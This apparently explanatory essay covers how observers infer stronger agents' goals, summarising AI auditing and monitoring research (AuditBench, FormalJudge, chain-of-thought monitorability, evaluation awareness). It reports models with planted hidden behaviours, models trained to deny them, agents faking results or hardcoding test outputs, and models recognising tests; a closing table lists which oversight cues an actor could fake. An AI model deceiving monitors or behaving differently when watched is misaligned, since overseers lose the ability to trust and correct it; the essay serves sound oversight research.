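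A more obvious limit of inverse planning comes from the observer, which has to work out the most efficient way to reach each goal on its list, while the actor has to plan for only one. An observer that plans exactly as well as the actor can therefore run out of time where the actor would not.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed their algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, to avoid most of this work. It assumes that the actor doesn't plan the whole route in advance either. The actor searches until it has used up a limited budget, follows the most promising partial plan, and then plans again. In their experiments, the budget allowed the actor to consider an average of 38 situations per search.

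The algorithm starts with a set of guesses, each combining a possible goal with a partial plan for reaching it. When the actor moves, the algorithm gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the move. It extends a plan only when the actor has reached the end of it or done something that isn't in it. If a few guesses hold nearly all the weight, it discards the unlikely ones and copies the likely ones. It can also bring back a goal that it discarded too early. In the main experiments it needed only ten guesses per goal.

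Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this with a method that tries to work out the best action for every goal in every situation before the actor moves. The table shows each method's preparation time and how often it ranked the right goal first after three-quarters of the actor's moves.

| Task | Goals | Possible situations | Sequential Inverse Plan Search | Planning everything first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
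| Taxi | 3 | 125 | 13 s, 67% | 2 s, 92% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | about 100,000 | 3 s, 74% | 3,326 s, 33% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | about 100,000 | 21 s, 91% | 687 s, 56% |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | about 10³⁰ | 375 s, 87% | 18,038 s, 5% |

Planning everything first did better in the smallest task. In the gem and server tasks it did no better than guessing, even after five hours of preparation on the servers. A second version knew in advance which situations the actor would pass through and concentrated its planning on them. On the servers, it ranked the right goal first every time. Both versions saw the same behaviour, so the first version's failure there came from a limit of the observer. No real observer could use the second version, because it would have to know the actor's moves before they happened.

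Assuming a limited planner also seems to match how people interpret one another. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) showed 18 people an agent that wanted a red gem but used a key too early and could no longer reach it. People recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it unlocked the first of the two doors in its way. A model that allowed for short-sighted plans made the same inference. A model that allowed only for random slips shifted probability towards a yellow gem, because the agent could still reach that one.

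### When the actor plans further than the observer

It is less clear that the method works when the actor plans much better than the observer assumes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested this on a small scale. In the gem task, the algorithm ranked the right goal first in 73 per cent of cases when the actor planned as assumed, and in 80 per cent when the actor planned perfectly. The figure was 90 per cent when the actor allowed for the maze's walls in estimating distances but the algorithm assumed it ignored them. In the blocks task, a perfect planner's goal was somewhat harder to infer, with the right goal ranked first in 80 per cent of cases, compared with 87 per cent when the actor planned as assumed.

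A better planner's goal can be easier to infer because the planner makes fewer detours. But these puzzles were simple enough that the algorithm's short searches probably found most of the moves a perfect planner would make. A larger gap could have the opposite effect. Suppose an actor wants A and makes a move that helps only twelve moves later, while the observer's simulated planners look five moves ahead. Those planners would make the move 1 per cent of the time if they wanted A and 20 per cent of the time if they wanted B, so the observer's odds shift by a factor of 20 towards B. If the observer could look twelve moves ahead, it might find that an actor wanting A would make the move 90 per cent of the time, which would shift the odds by a factor of 4.5 towards A.

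The observer could give its simulated planners a larger search budget, but it has to run their searches itself. With ten guesses for each of 20 goals, it may need up to 200 searches, each as deep as the actor's single search. The algorithm saves effort by assuming that the actor's planning takes little computation to imitate, which is false when the actor plans further than the observer can.

An observer that can't follow an actor's plan at first may still recognise the goal later. If the actor has three options at each of 20 steps, there are about 3.5 billion possible sequences, but after 15 steps only 243 remain. Even a weak planner can check those and see which goals are now close. It can plan less well than the actor as long as it understands the last few steps. By then it may be too late to stop an action that can't be undone.

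## Auditors and monitors watching language models

People can ask a language model what it is trying to do, and many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This gives an observer more evidence than the path of a dot or a robot arm, although the answer may be false and the reasoning may leave out what mattered. Researchers have studied two kinds of observer. An auditor questions a model to find out how it behaves, and can choose which situations to put it in. A monitor reads what the model does while it works, without choosing the situations. In most of these studies the observer is also a language model, so researchers can choose how capable the observer and the observed model are.

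### Models with planted behaviours

Audits of real models are hard to score because nobody knows for certain what there is to find. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues therefore trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, to each show one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters every user, and another grows more excited as a conversation goes on. Others favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, try to make the user emotionally attached, or invent citations when someone asks for sources on AI safety.

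The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In one, they trained the model on conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with ordinary ones. In the other, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which it had supposedly shown the behaviour. Many of these models then produced confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues report confessions on about 51 per cent of test prompts for the models trained on documents, and on about 9 per cent for those trained on conversations.

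A second round of training taught the models not to confess to their planted behaviours. The milder version trained them to copy answers that did not reveal the behaviour. The harsher version also penalised confessions, and cut the confession rates to about 2 and 1 per cent. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession gives 56 models.

The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could give instructions to the model it was auditing (the target), send it messages and continue the conversation. Once it had written 25,000 tokens, or pieces of words, it had to make ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The auditor ran 16 audits of each target with each set of tools.

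With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of audits. (Sheshadri and colleagues reported about 37 per cent in March 2026, possibly because they had corrected an error in some models' training data and repeated the experiments.) The agent reliably found behaviours like flattery, which show up in ordinary replies. Its allowance of ten guesses was generous, because an overseer with ten suspicions about a model would still have to find out which was right.

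The agent's success rate rose above 50 per cent when a second model helped it vary its prompts. The second model wrote 20 or 100 different prompts at a time, ran them all on the target and gave the agent the results. With this help, the agent succeeded in 51.6 per cent of audits when the prompts began the target's reply for it, 58.0 per cent when they had the target continue a piece of plain text, and 53.2 per cent when they had it write the user's side of the conversation. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, none of these three techniques did better than ordinary conversation. In two-thirds of the audits that offered text continuation, the agent never tried it.

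### A behaviour the auditor never triggers

One of the models gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. If each of an auditor's messages has a 1 in 500 chance of mentioning working at Anthropic, the auditor has only about an 18 per cent chance of triggering the behaviour within 100 messages. Until that happens, even a very clever auditor learns nothing about it from the replies. The chess program that protected its queen posed the same problem in any game where giving up the queen would not have helped.

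Triggering the behaviour once is not enough either. A model that praises a researcher's plan may praise everybody's, or the plan may be good. The auditor has to submit similar work while posing as somebody else and compare the replies.

In AuditBench, the agent rarely found this favouritism through ordinary conversation. But when the target had to write the user's side, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training material had featured such people. The agent then tested how the target treated people from different AI laboratories, and saw the favouritism. With the tool that generated varied prompts of this kind, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 audits of the version trained on conversations. Both versions had received the milder training against confessing. The clue came from the material the researchers had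 used to plant the behaviour, and a goal that a model picked up in another way might not leave one.

### Looking inside the model

These techniques need only black-box access, the ability to see a model's inputs and outputs but not its internal computations. Sheshadri and colleagues also gave the agent white-box tools, which work on the target's internal activity. Sparse autoencoders break that activity into features that people can label, and activation oracles are language models trained to describe it in words. Steering adds a pattern to the activity, such as one associated with honest answers, to change how the target replies.

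White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models trained on documents and with the milder training against confession, but lowered it by between 3 and 4 percentage points on models with the harsher training. Steering for honesty did worst, with 22.3 per cent success overall. The steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on these.

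White-box tools helped most with a model that was sceptical of laws regulating AI. The agent found this scepticism in 1 of 16 audits by conversation alone, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with activation oracles. The sparse autoencoder showed features about AI governance. Even for this model, two of the tools that generated varied prompts led to success in 15 of 16 audits without access to the model's internals.

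Sometimes the agent had good evidence and missed what it meant. One target fakes solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into the program. The sparse autoencoder showed features about input and output formats in competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. For the target that grows steadily more excited, the agent read summaries describing the growing excitement but mistook this for a tendency to agree with the user.

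Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of the right one. Here the agent presumably had the concepts it needed but left the correct hypothesis off its list.

An auditor can get ideas for the list by comparing a model with an earlier version of itself. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* introduces one method for examining how further training changed the model's internal weights, and another for exaggerating the differences between what the two versions write. Both methods need a version from before the behaviour appeared, which may not exist if a goal developed gradually throughout training.

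### Planted habits and a stronger auditor

Success on AuditBench is only weak evidence that an auditor could find a goal that arose on its own during training. Many of the planted behaviours are habits that need not serve a goal, such as inventing citations. The researchers also planted each behaviour through brief, narrow training, which they note tends to leave a small, readable change in the model. A behaviour that emerged more diffusely could be harder to find. They also trained the models to deny the behaviours, but not to suppress them during an audit.

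The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, is newer than Llama 3.3 70B, the model it examined, and almost certainly more capable. It still failed in 42 per cent of audits with the best tool. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the harsher training, it succeeded in only 22.2 per cent of audits on average. A weaker auditor would probably have done worse.

People have had mixed success in similar exercises. Sheshadri and colleagues cite one in which three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its training scored it. In another, black-box access was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

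### Weaker monitors

AuditBench used the same auditor throughout, so it does not show how success depends on the capability gap. Research on weak-to-strong generalisation began in 2023 and asked whether a weak model's supervision could bring out useful behaviour in a stronger one, according to *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026). A monitor instead has to tell from the stronger model's behaviour whether something is wrong.

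In *FormalJudge*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models notice that an agent has faked its results. The agents had tasks in fields such as medicine, law and finance, and sometimes invented files or findings instead of admitting failure. Four sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, served as both agents and judges, which made 16 pairings. For each size of agent, the judges saw 200 deceptive runs and 200 honest ones, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The judges were right 78 to 85 per cent of the time about the smallest agent, but only 62 to 71 per cent about the largest. Smaller judges did worse than larger ones.

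A capability gap may not explain this, because Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge, had similar trouble. The table shows how often it was right about seven agents on three sets of tasks.

| Agent | Faked results | Unsafe actions | Ignored requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71% | 62% | 61% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 69% | 60% | 68% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 67% | 53% | 66% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 63% | 57% | 59% |
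| GPT-4o | 62% | 58% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 61% | 58% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 72% | 63% |

Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on faked results fell from 71 to 63 per cent as the Qwen agents got larger, even though it is far more capable than any of them. Part of the decline therefore seems to come from the agent's own ability rather than its lead over the observer. Better models write more convincing fakes, which can fool even a strong observer.

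Zhou and colleagues describe a general decline as agents become more capable, but the other two columns show no steady trend. Greater capability may make an agent harder to read mainly when the agent is hiding something. The figures measure agreement with a panel of three leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5 itself, so some of the apparent mistakes may be errors by the panel.

Zhou and colleagues got better results by giving the judge less to decide. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a trip for at most $800, with the hotel stay starting on the day the flight arrives. The agent books a flight for $450 that arrives on 16 March and a hotel for $300 from 15 March. The judge model only has to pick out simple facts, such as the prices and dates, and a logic program checks them against the user's conditions. Here the total of $750 is within the limit, but the hotel stay starts a day too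 early. Judges using this method were right about faked results 91 to 96 per cent of the time, with little difference between small and large agents.

Like the computer check of the Riemann proof, this method tests only whether the result meets stated conditions. An agent could meet all of them while also pursuing another goal.

Other studies suggest that overseers do badly when they are much weaker than the models they oversee. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) estimated how often oversight would succeed in four games if each trusted model checked a stronger one, which then became the next overseer. For a total gap of 400 Elo points, the estimates were 51.7 per cent in a debate, 13.5 per cent in the party game Mafia, 10.0 per cent in finding harmful code and 9.4 per cent in a war game. For comparison, a chess player rated 400 points below an opponent should score about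 9 per cent.

A weak reviewer can also do harm by objecting to good work. *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026) tested 96 pairings in which one model reviewed another's answers. On programming tasks, review by the small model Llama 3.2 3B lowered the accuracy of the larger Qwen3 8B by 12.0 percentage points. Among 26 pairings where the reviewer was weaker by less than 8 points, seven beat the stronger model working alone and seven did significantly worse. These reviewers judged answers, not goals, but a monitor that mistakes a correct step for an error could also mistake it for a sign of bad intent.

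A stronger checker isn't always better. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), models checked one another's answers to two sets of questions. On open-ended trivia, stronger checkers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the gap in strength between the checker and the model it checked made no clear difference, and the best checkers were the same size as the model they checked but from a different family.

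### What one transcript can show

A monitor that reads a single transcript cannot answer some questions at any level of ability. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, points out that whether a model behaves differently when it believes someone is watching is a fact about two runs, so neither run can establish it alone. Xu gives a limit on how well any monitor can do with one transcript:

best possible accuracy = ½ + ½ × TV

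Accuracy here is the average of two rates: the share of bad runs the monitor catches and the share of good runs it passes. The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the transcripts of good and bad runs differ. It is 0 if they look the same and 1 if they never look alike. At TV = 0.5, the best possible monitor has an accuracy of 75 per cent.

Xu tested nine language models as monitors of an assistant that tells customers their personal details but sometimes gives them another customer's. When the assistant gave a wrong detail of the right kind, such as somebody else's address, the transcript contained no sign of the error, and the monitors scored about 50 per cent, the best possible score. When the assistant gave a blood group as a delivery address, a 20-line program could catch every case, but the monitors averaged only 60.9 per cent.

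More capable monitors did not do reliably better, although nine models are too few to rule out a moderate effect. In a further comparison, telling the monitors to check whether the answer was the right kind of thing raised their average from 58.9 to 83.8 per cent, so they could spot the error but had not been checking for it.

A second run removes the limit. When monitors had a real second run, in which the other customer's data was changed, and a rule for comparing the two runs, they averaged 90.0 per cent. When Xu told them to imagine the second run instead, they scored 50.4 per cent.

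### Written reasoning as evidence of goals

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI finds that this reasoning is generally easy to monitor today. A chain of thought is useful evidence of a model's goals only if it affects what the model does and includes the factors that decided the answer.

In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) tested whether a model's answers depend on the reasoning steps it writes. Models had to track four letters in four boxes through up to 24 swaps, writing down the arrangement after each swap. Xin replaced one of these written arrangements with a wrong one and let the model continue. A model that relies on what it has written should carry the mistake through to its answer.

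In the Qwen3 family, the answer followed the altered step 16 to 18 per cent of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 97 to 100 per cent at 14 billion. Part of the difference is because the smallest models often could not track the boxes, but reliance on the written steps still rose with size when Xin counted only problems where the model had been right up to that point. Without written steps, even the largest models did no better than chance with four or more swaps.

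These models needed the text as working memory. Leading models are far larger and may be able to do more reasoning without writing it down. A goal may also influence an answer without appearing in the written reasoning. A model that favours one country's interests has to work through a policy question step by step, but it need not write down which country it favours.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MonitorBench*, used 1,514 cases across 19 tasks to test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. In some cases, the researchers add something that affects the answer, such as a hint, and a monitor has to recognise its influence. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) explains the scoring. Suppose a model gives a particular answer 80 per cent of the time with a hint and 20 per cent of the time without it. When the model gives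 that answer with the hint, the hint must be responsible at least three-quarters of the time. If the monitor detects the hint's influence in 60 per cent of all the hinted responses that give that answer, the score is 0.6 ÷ 0.75 = 0.8.

Wang and colleagues found that more capable models tended to score lower. Models scored higher on tasks they could answer only by reasoning through the deciding factor, which fits Xin's result. Under stress tests, scores on some of the other tasks fell by up to 30 per cent.

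The evidence that capability makes reasoning less informative is mixed. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found a weak relationship between a model's capability and how informative its reasoning was, and the relationship varied by subject. For one 4-billion-parameter model, better performance went with less informative reasoning in mathematics but more informative reasoning in programming. Monitors can also fail when a model needs its written steps. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found such cases, in which the monitor missed a key influence on the answer.

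The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that the ability to monitor a model's reasoning through its chain of thought is fragile, and that technical and commercial pressures could eliminate it. There are already some signs of this. Anthropic describes the reasoning text of Mythos 5 as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models.

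### When the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that knows it is being watched can make its behaviour uninformative. The dogs could check the informants who knowingly pointed to an empty bucket, because they had seen where the food went, but an auditor often has no separate way to check a model.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is badly behaved, meaning that it would misbehave in one in five test scenarios if it believed they were real. A well-behaved model would never misbehave. If the model believes every scenario is real and behaves well in ten of them, the probability that it is badly behaved falls to about 1.2 per cent. If a badly behaved model would recognise nine in ten scenarios as tests and behave well in those, the same ten results lower the probability only to 8.3 per cent,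 and the auditor would need about a hundred scenarios to lower it to 1.5 per cent. If a badly behaved model would recognise every test, the probability stays at 10 per cent no matter how many tests the model passes.

A model may also do something harmful in a test because it thinks nothing there is real, which can make it look more dangerous than it is.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The models read records of 413 test conversations and 333 real ones, and answered questions such as whether the exchange seemed intended for practical use or for assessment. Each model's score, AUROC, is here the probability that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model tested in each company's family did best.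 Anthropic's models rose from 0.76 to 0.89, Google's from 0.76 to 0.87 and OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83.

These scores show what models can do when asked, not how often they think about it unprompted. The question may make a model more suspicious, and a model could also hide what it has noticed. The real conversations came from public collections and may differ from those of the companies' own users.

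Laboratories' own reports give some idea of how often models recognise, without prompting, that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which found that the rate at which the model mentioned being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that later served as AuditBench's investigator. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic explains that it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations because the model had often shown that it recognised the scenarios.

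A model may also recognise a test and not mention it. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs in the model's internal activity that it suspected a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. Anthropic describes the later Mythos 5's rates of test awareness as significant and "not always verbalized". It also reports that Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more than earlier models did. The percentages in these reports are not directly comparable, because some are based on what a model writes and others on its internal activity.

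It is less clear how much awareness of being tested changes what models do. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises the evidence. In one study, adding or removing thoughts about being tested in a model's written reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. In another, the same kind of change had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight models. Models often behave more safely when they mention being tested, but this is only a correlation. A high rate of awareness therefore doesn't show that a model is pretending, though it does make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of its goals.

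Access to a model's internal activity can help an auditor decide which results to discount because the model suspected a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found signs of this awareness in the internal activity of all six open-weight models it examined, with a best AUROC above 0.7 for each. At that accuracy, an auditor would still often fail to notice that a model suspects a test.

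To find out whether a model behaves differently when watched, an auditor also needs runs in which the model believes that nobody is watching. These become harder to produce on purpose as models get better at recognising tests. Records of real use provide some, but they cover only situations that have already come up, and the behaviour an auditor most needs to rule out may be too harmful to allow even once.

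## Ants and people: a thought experiment about goals the observer cannot conceive

In every case so far, the observer could at least have considered the right goal. An infant can think of wanting a ball, and a novice can imagine a chess program that plays for a draw. But a much stronger actor might want something the observer has no concept of. People can't describe a goal they have no concept of, but they can consider which of their own goals a weaker mind watching them couldn't conceive of.

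### The anteater farms

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow got people to do what ants want, as ants understand it. The chapter consists largely of short memoirs by such people. The earliest describes people who build bridges for their colony and take deep satisfaction in spearing any anteater that comes near. These people never study disease, so they have no idea what to do when ants start dying in large numbers.

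Another memoir describes people with more freedom, who have started to breed anteaters for the satisfaction of killing them. Their farms cover a significant fraction of the land. They drop each anteater right next to a colony and then rush to kill it. Sometimes it eats many ants first, which saddens them. The people could not explain this to the ants, who cannot understand what an anteater farm is. Conitzer comments that ants who did understand would think this worse than having no people around.

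Conitzer's chapter is about instructions, and argues that people may be unable to give a superintelligent AI sensible ones because it will have options they could not have imagined. Many warnings about AI describe results that people could have foreseen, such as a system turning everything into paperclips. The ants, however, could not have foreseen the farms, and Conitzer suspects that people might likewise never be able to know what had happened to them.

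We can extend the story beyond that argument by asking what an ant would infer from watching people. An ant at the colony sees an anteater appear and people hurry to kill it, as they would if they wanted to protect the ants. The bridge-builders and the farmers look the same to the ant. They differ in where the anteaters come from, which the ant can neither see nor understand.

A shrewder ant might conclude that people want to kill anteaters. It still wouldn't expect the farms, because someone who wants anteaters dead has no obvious reason to breed more. To expect them, it would have to distinguish wanting fewer anteaters from wanting to kill as many as possible, which is hard without the idea that people can breed animals. An observer who doesn't understand a possible plan can therefore fail to tell two goals apart.

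The ants could also mistake help for harm. In one memoir, people may take only actions that ants can recognise, such as turning an ant away from a place. When the people find an ant with a deadly fungus, they lead it away from the colony and keep the other ants from following. The ants don't know about infection, so they might think the people are driving off a nestmate for no reason.

In other cases the ants could be right about the goal without understanding the plan. In one memoir, people fill Mars with laboratories and spread through the galaxy, all to keep the ants safe. The ants don't know what a planet is, but an ant that thought people wanted to protect the colony would be correct.

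The last memoir reverses the roles, so that the observer is far more intelligent than the actor. A council of people tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what people understand. It decides, for example, that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. The council's only evidence is the ants' behaviour and very limited communication with them, and people disagree about how to interpret it. Conitzer doubts that the question is even meaningful, because ants that could understand it would have to be different creatures. The evidence may not contain an answer, even for a much more intelligent observer.

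### Growing surer of the wrong goal

Suppose an ant considers only two explanations for why people kill anteaters. If people want to protect the colony, they would kill 80 per cent of anteaters before any ants are lost. If they are hunting anteaters for food and don't care about the ants, they would kill 50 per cent in time. In fact they are running the farms, and they kill two-thirds in time. The ant starts by giving each explanation a probability of 0.5, which leaves zero for farming.

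In a typical three attacks, people kill two anteaters in time and one too late. This multiplies the odds of protection over food by

(0.8 ÷ 0.5)² × (0.2 ÷ 0.5) = 1.024

So the ant learns almost nothing from three attacks. But after 300 attacks in these proportions, the odds are about 11 to 1 in favour of protection, and after 900 they are about 1,230 to 1. The probability of farming stays at zero, as it must for any goal that starts at zero. If the ant had initially given farming one chance in a million, the first 300 attacks would have made it the most probable explanation, at odds of about 4 to 1.

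The three percentages come from an abstract example in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), which explains the result with a theorem that Berk proved in 1966. As evidence accumulates, belief settles on whichever hypothesis on the list makes predictions closest to the truth. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(outcome | true goal) × ln [P(outcome | true goal) ÷ P(outcome | listed goal)]

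The sum runs over the possible outcomes, and D is zero when the listed goal predicts exactly what happens. Here D is about 0.049 for protection and 0.057 for food, so neither goal predicts exactly what happens, but the difference of 0.008 per attack eventually makes the ant practically certain that the goal is protection. Its confidence reflects how much better protection fits than food, not how well protection fits.

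A longer list of hypotheses won't necessarily help. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves a similar result for an observer with infinitely many hypotheses, whose belief concentrates on those closest to the truth among the ones the prior allows. These theorems assume that observations are independent, which is reasonable for repeated attacks on a colony but less so for the steps of a single plan.

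### Noticing that nothing on the list fits

The ant could discover its mistake by checking its predictions. If people were protecting the colony, they would have killed about 240 of the first 300 anteaters in time, but they killed only 200. A shortfall that large would happen by chance less than once in ten million times. But the ant's calculation of the odds doesn't include this check, because it only compares the listed goals with one another.

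*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* shows how strange the result can be. Suppose people killed every anteater in time. The ant would become more certain that people were protecting it, but would still expect them to be too late in one attack out of five. Under that expectation, a perfect record would become less likely with each attack, and its probability after 50 attacks would be about 1 in 70,000.

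Robots can misread people in the same way. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm because it is too close to her body. The robot has no concept of distance from people. It detects that the push has changed its distance from the table, and wrongly learns to stay closer to the table.

Their solution relies on the efficiency assumption. Someone who wanted the arm closer to the table would push it straight down, so a mostly sideways push suggests that she wanted something else. The robot estimates β, the measure of how reliably an actor avoids waste, from the push itself:

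β = k ÷ 2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)

Here ‖u‖ is the strength of the push, ‖u*‖ is the strength of the gentlest push that would have had the same effect on the things the robot knows about, and k is a constant that depends on the robot's design. If the person pushed much harder than necessary, β is small and the robot learns little from the push. Bobu and colleagues tested this on pushes from 12 people, and the estimated β was significantly higher when people were correcting something the robot knew about.

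*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to whole demonstrations. A robot was learning how to move cups from a shelf to a table. It could consider three aims: moving efficiently, staying close to the table and avoiding a laptop. After a perfect demonstration of staying close to the table, it favoured the right aim with a high β. After a real person's less exact demonstration, it still favoured the right aim, but with a lower β. After a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body, an aim it could not represent, it spread its belief almost evenly over every combination of the three aims, all with the lowest values of β. A robot in this state can stop and ask the person for clarification.

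This warning fails when a listed goal explains the behaviour fairly well, because the robot treats the remaining mismatch as noise. Bobu and colleagues expect this to happen more often as robots consider more possible goals, and think that only much more human input can reveal the problem. The ant could easily make the same mistake if it doesn't know how skilled people are at killing anteaters. It can conclude that they are trying to protect the colony and succeed two-thirds of the time. That explanation fits the record perfectly, so the ant no longer has any reason to suspect that people have a goal it hasn't considered.

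A weaker observer will also get false alarms, because an action can look wasteful when the observer has just missed a fact or a good plan. The robot knew how each push would move its arm, so it could tell whether a push was wasteful. The commentators who thought AlphaGo was giving up points for nothing lacked that kind of knowledge about its moves.

If a goal is missing from those the observer is considering, the observer has to think of it. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025), a language model proposes new goals or refines old ones after each round of conversation with a person, who can help by saying what they want in words the model already understands. The anteater farmers could not explain their goal to the ants this way, even if they wanted to.

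### Whether people can extend their concepts far enough

Unlike ants, people have language, mathematics and instruments, which have given them concepts such as infection and planets. Perhaps they could also learn the concepts needed to understand a much stronger mind. David Deutsch, who founded quantum computing, makes the strongest version of this claim in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *David Deutsch*. He argues that a human brain can run any program a computer can, limited only by speed and memory, and that technology can add both. When people ask what would happen if a stronger mind were to us as we are to ants, he replies that part of the difference is hardware, which is easy to fix.

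The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that some concepts might be beyond people, however much hardware they add, just as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch answers that if understanding such a concept took a special kind of brain tissue, an artificial device could do the tissue's job by computing the same signals. Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, doubts that anyone could expand a brain's speed and memory so easily.

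Even if Deutsch is right, the argument may not help an overseer whose brain stays as it is. Conitzer excludes cyborgs and biological enhancement, and allows people to use AI only as a tool they communicate with.

Running a program is also different from understanding it. The forum post *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* gives the example of a kindergarten child who could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic. The child could then, in principle, do any computation, but would have no idea what any of it was for. A reader's reply adds that we can't know whether people can understand everything, because an idea they are unable to think of would never occur to them.

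*What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022) takes the opposite view to Deutsch. It describes language as perhaps the most important aid to thought that people have developed, but also as "horribly limited". *Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable*, from If Anyone Builds It, is more optimistic about science. It suggests that no one would really claim that scientists a million years from now will understand little more about intelligence than people did in 2025. They probably will understand far more, but an overseer has to judge an AI system long before then.

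Conitzer finds it plausible that language, culture and help from AI will let people understand much more than they do now. But that would not mean people could learn to understand everything important. Conitzer sees quantum physics as some evidence that they can't, because people still lack a good intuitive grasp of it a century after its development.

The same example can support a more hopeful conclusion about inferring goals. Physicists make excellent predictions with quantum mechanics even though they lack that intuitive grasp, so an observer might likewise test a goal that it could write down as a formula but not really understand. It would still have to come up with the formula first, just as the ant would have had to think of farming before it could assign that goal even a one-in-a-million probability.

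### Whether AI is to people as people are to ants

Conitzer points out that people and ants both evolved, whereas people make AI. This difference matters more for inferring goals than for the chapter's argument, because ants had no part in shaping what people want, but developers choose what an AI learns from and what they reward. They can use this knowledge to decide which goals to consider before they see any behaviour, although CoinRun shows that an agent can still learn a goal its developers did not intend.

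An AI that learned from human text may also share many human concepts. Conitzer considers whether people will build something like themselves, or something that imitates them extremely well without understanding much. Either would probably be easier for people to interpret than people are for ants. But AlphaZero played chess against itself and developed ideas that grandmasters had to study to learn, so further training by trial and error might take a language model beyond the concepts in its text. Even an AI that knows every human concept can have a goal that none of them describes well.

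Conitzer also accepts that today's language models do not have human-level intelligence across the board, so they are not as far above people as people are above ants. Such a gap may not even have a definite size. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that there is no principled way to combine abilities at many tasks into a single score, because equally plausible weightings would give very different results. It predicts that AI will surpass people at some tasks and make surprising errors at others, sometimes within the same area.

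This makes the ant analogy less convincing as a picture of AI in general, but it doesn't remove the problem of inconceivable goals. An actor can have such a goal if it has just one important concept that its observer lacks. Conitzer thinks an AI that is vastly superior to people in some respects and inferior in others is more realistic than one that is only slightly ahead in everything. Such an AI could have a goal that people can't conceive of in its strongest area and still make mistakes elsewhere that any person would notice.

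## Which cues stay readable, and how far the animal cases carry over to AI

An observer who can't follow a stronger actor's plan may still learn about its goal from other cues. The same few cues recur across the cases involving infants, animals, game programs and AI models. They differ in how much they require of the observer and in how easily an actor could fake them.

| Cue | What the observer needs | What the actor has to do | Can the actor fake it? |
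|---|---|---|---|
| Final outcomes | To recognise the outcome and know how likely it was anyway | Reach its goal while the observer is watching | Only by giving up its goal or putting it off |
| Persistence by different routes | To see that different routes lead to the same end | Meet obstacles and keep going | Yes, by spending effort on a decoy |
| Reactions to failure | To tell a failed attempt from a success | Fail sometimes, then try again | Yes, cheaply |
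| Efficient movement | To know the available routes and their costs | Avoid waste | Yes, if it knows which routes the observer has missed |
| Signals addressed to the observer | To understand the signal and have grounds to trust it | Want the observer to understand | Yes, very cheaply |
| Behaviour when the situation changes | To think of a change that separates the possible goals | Believe that the new situation is real | Yes, if it recognises the test |

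### Outcomes, and actors that can wait

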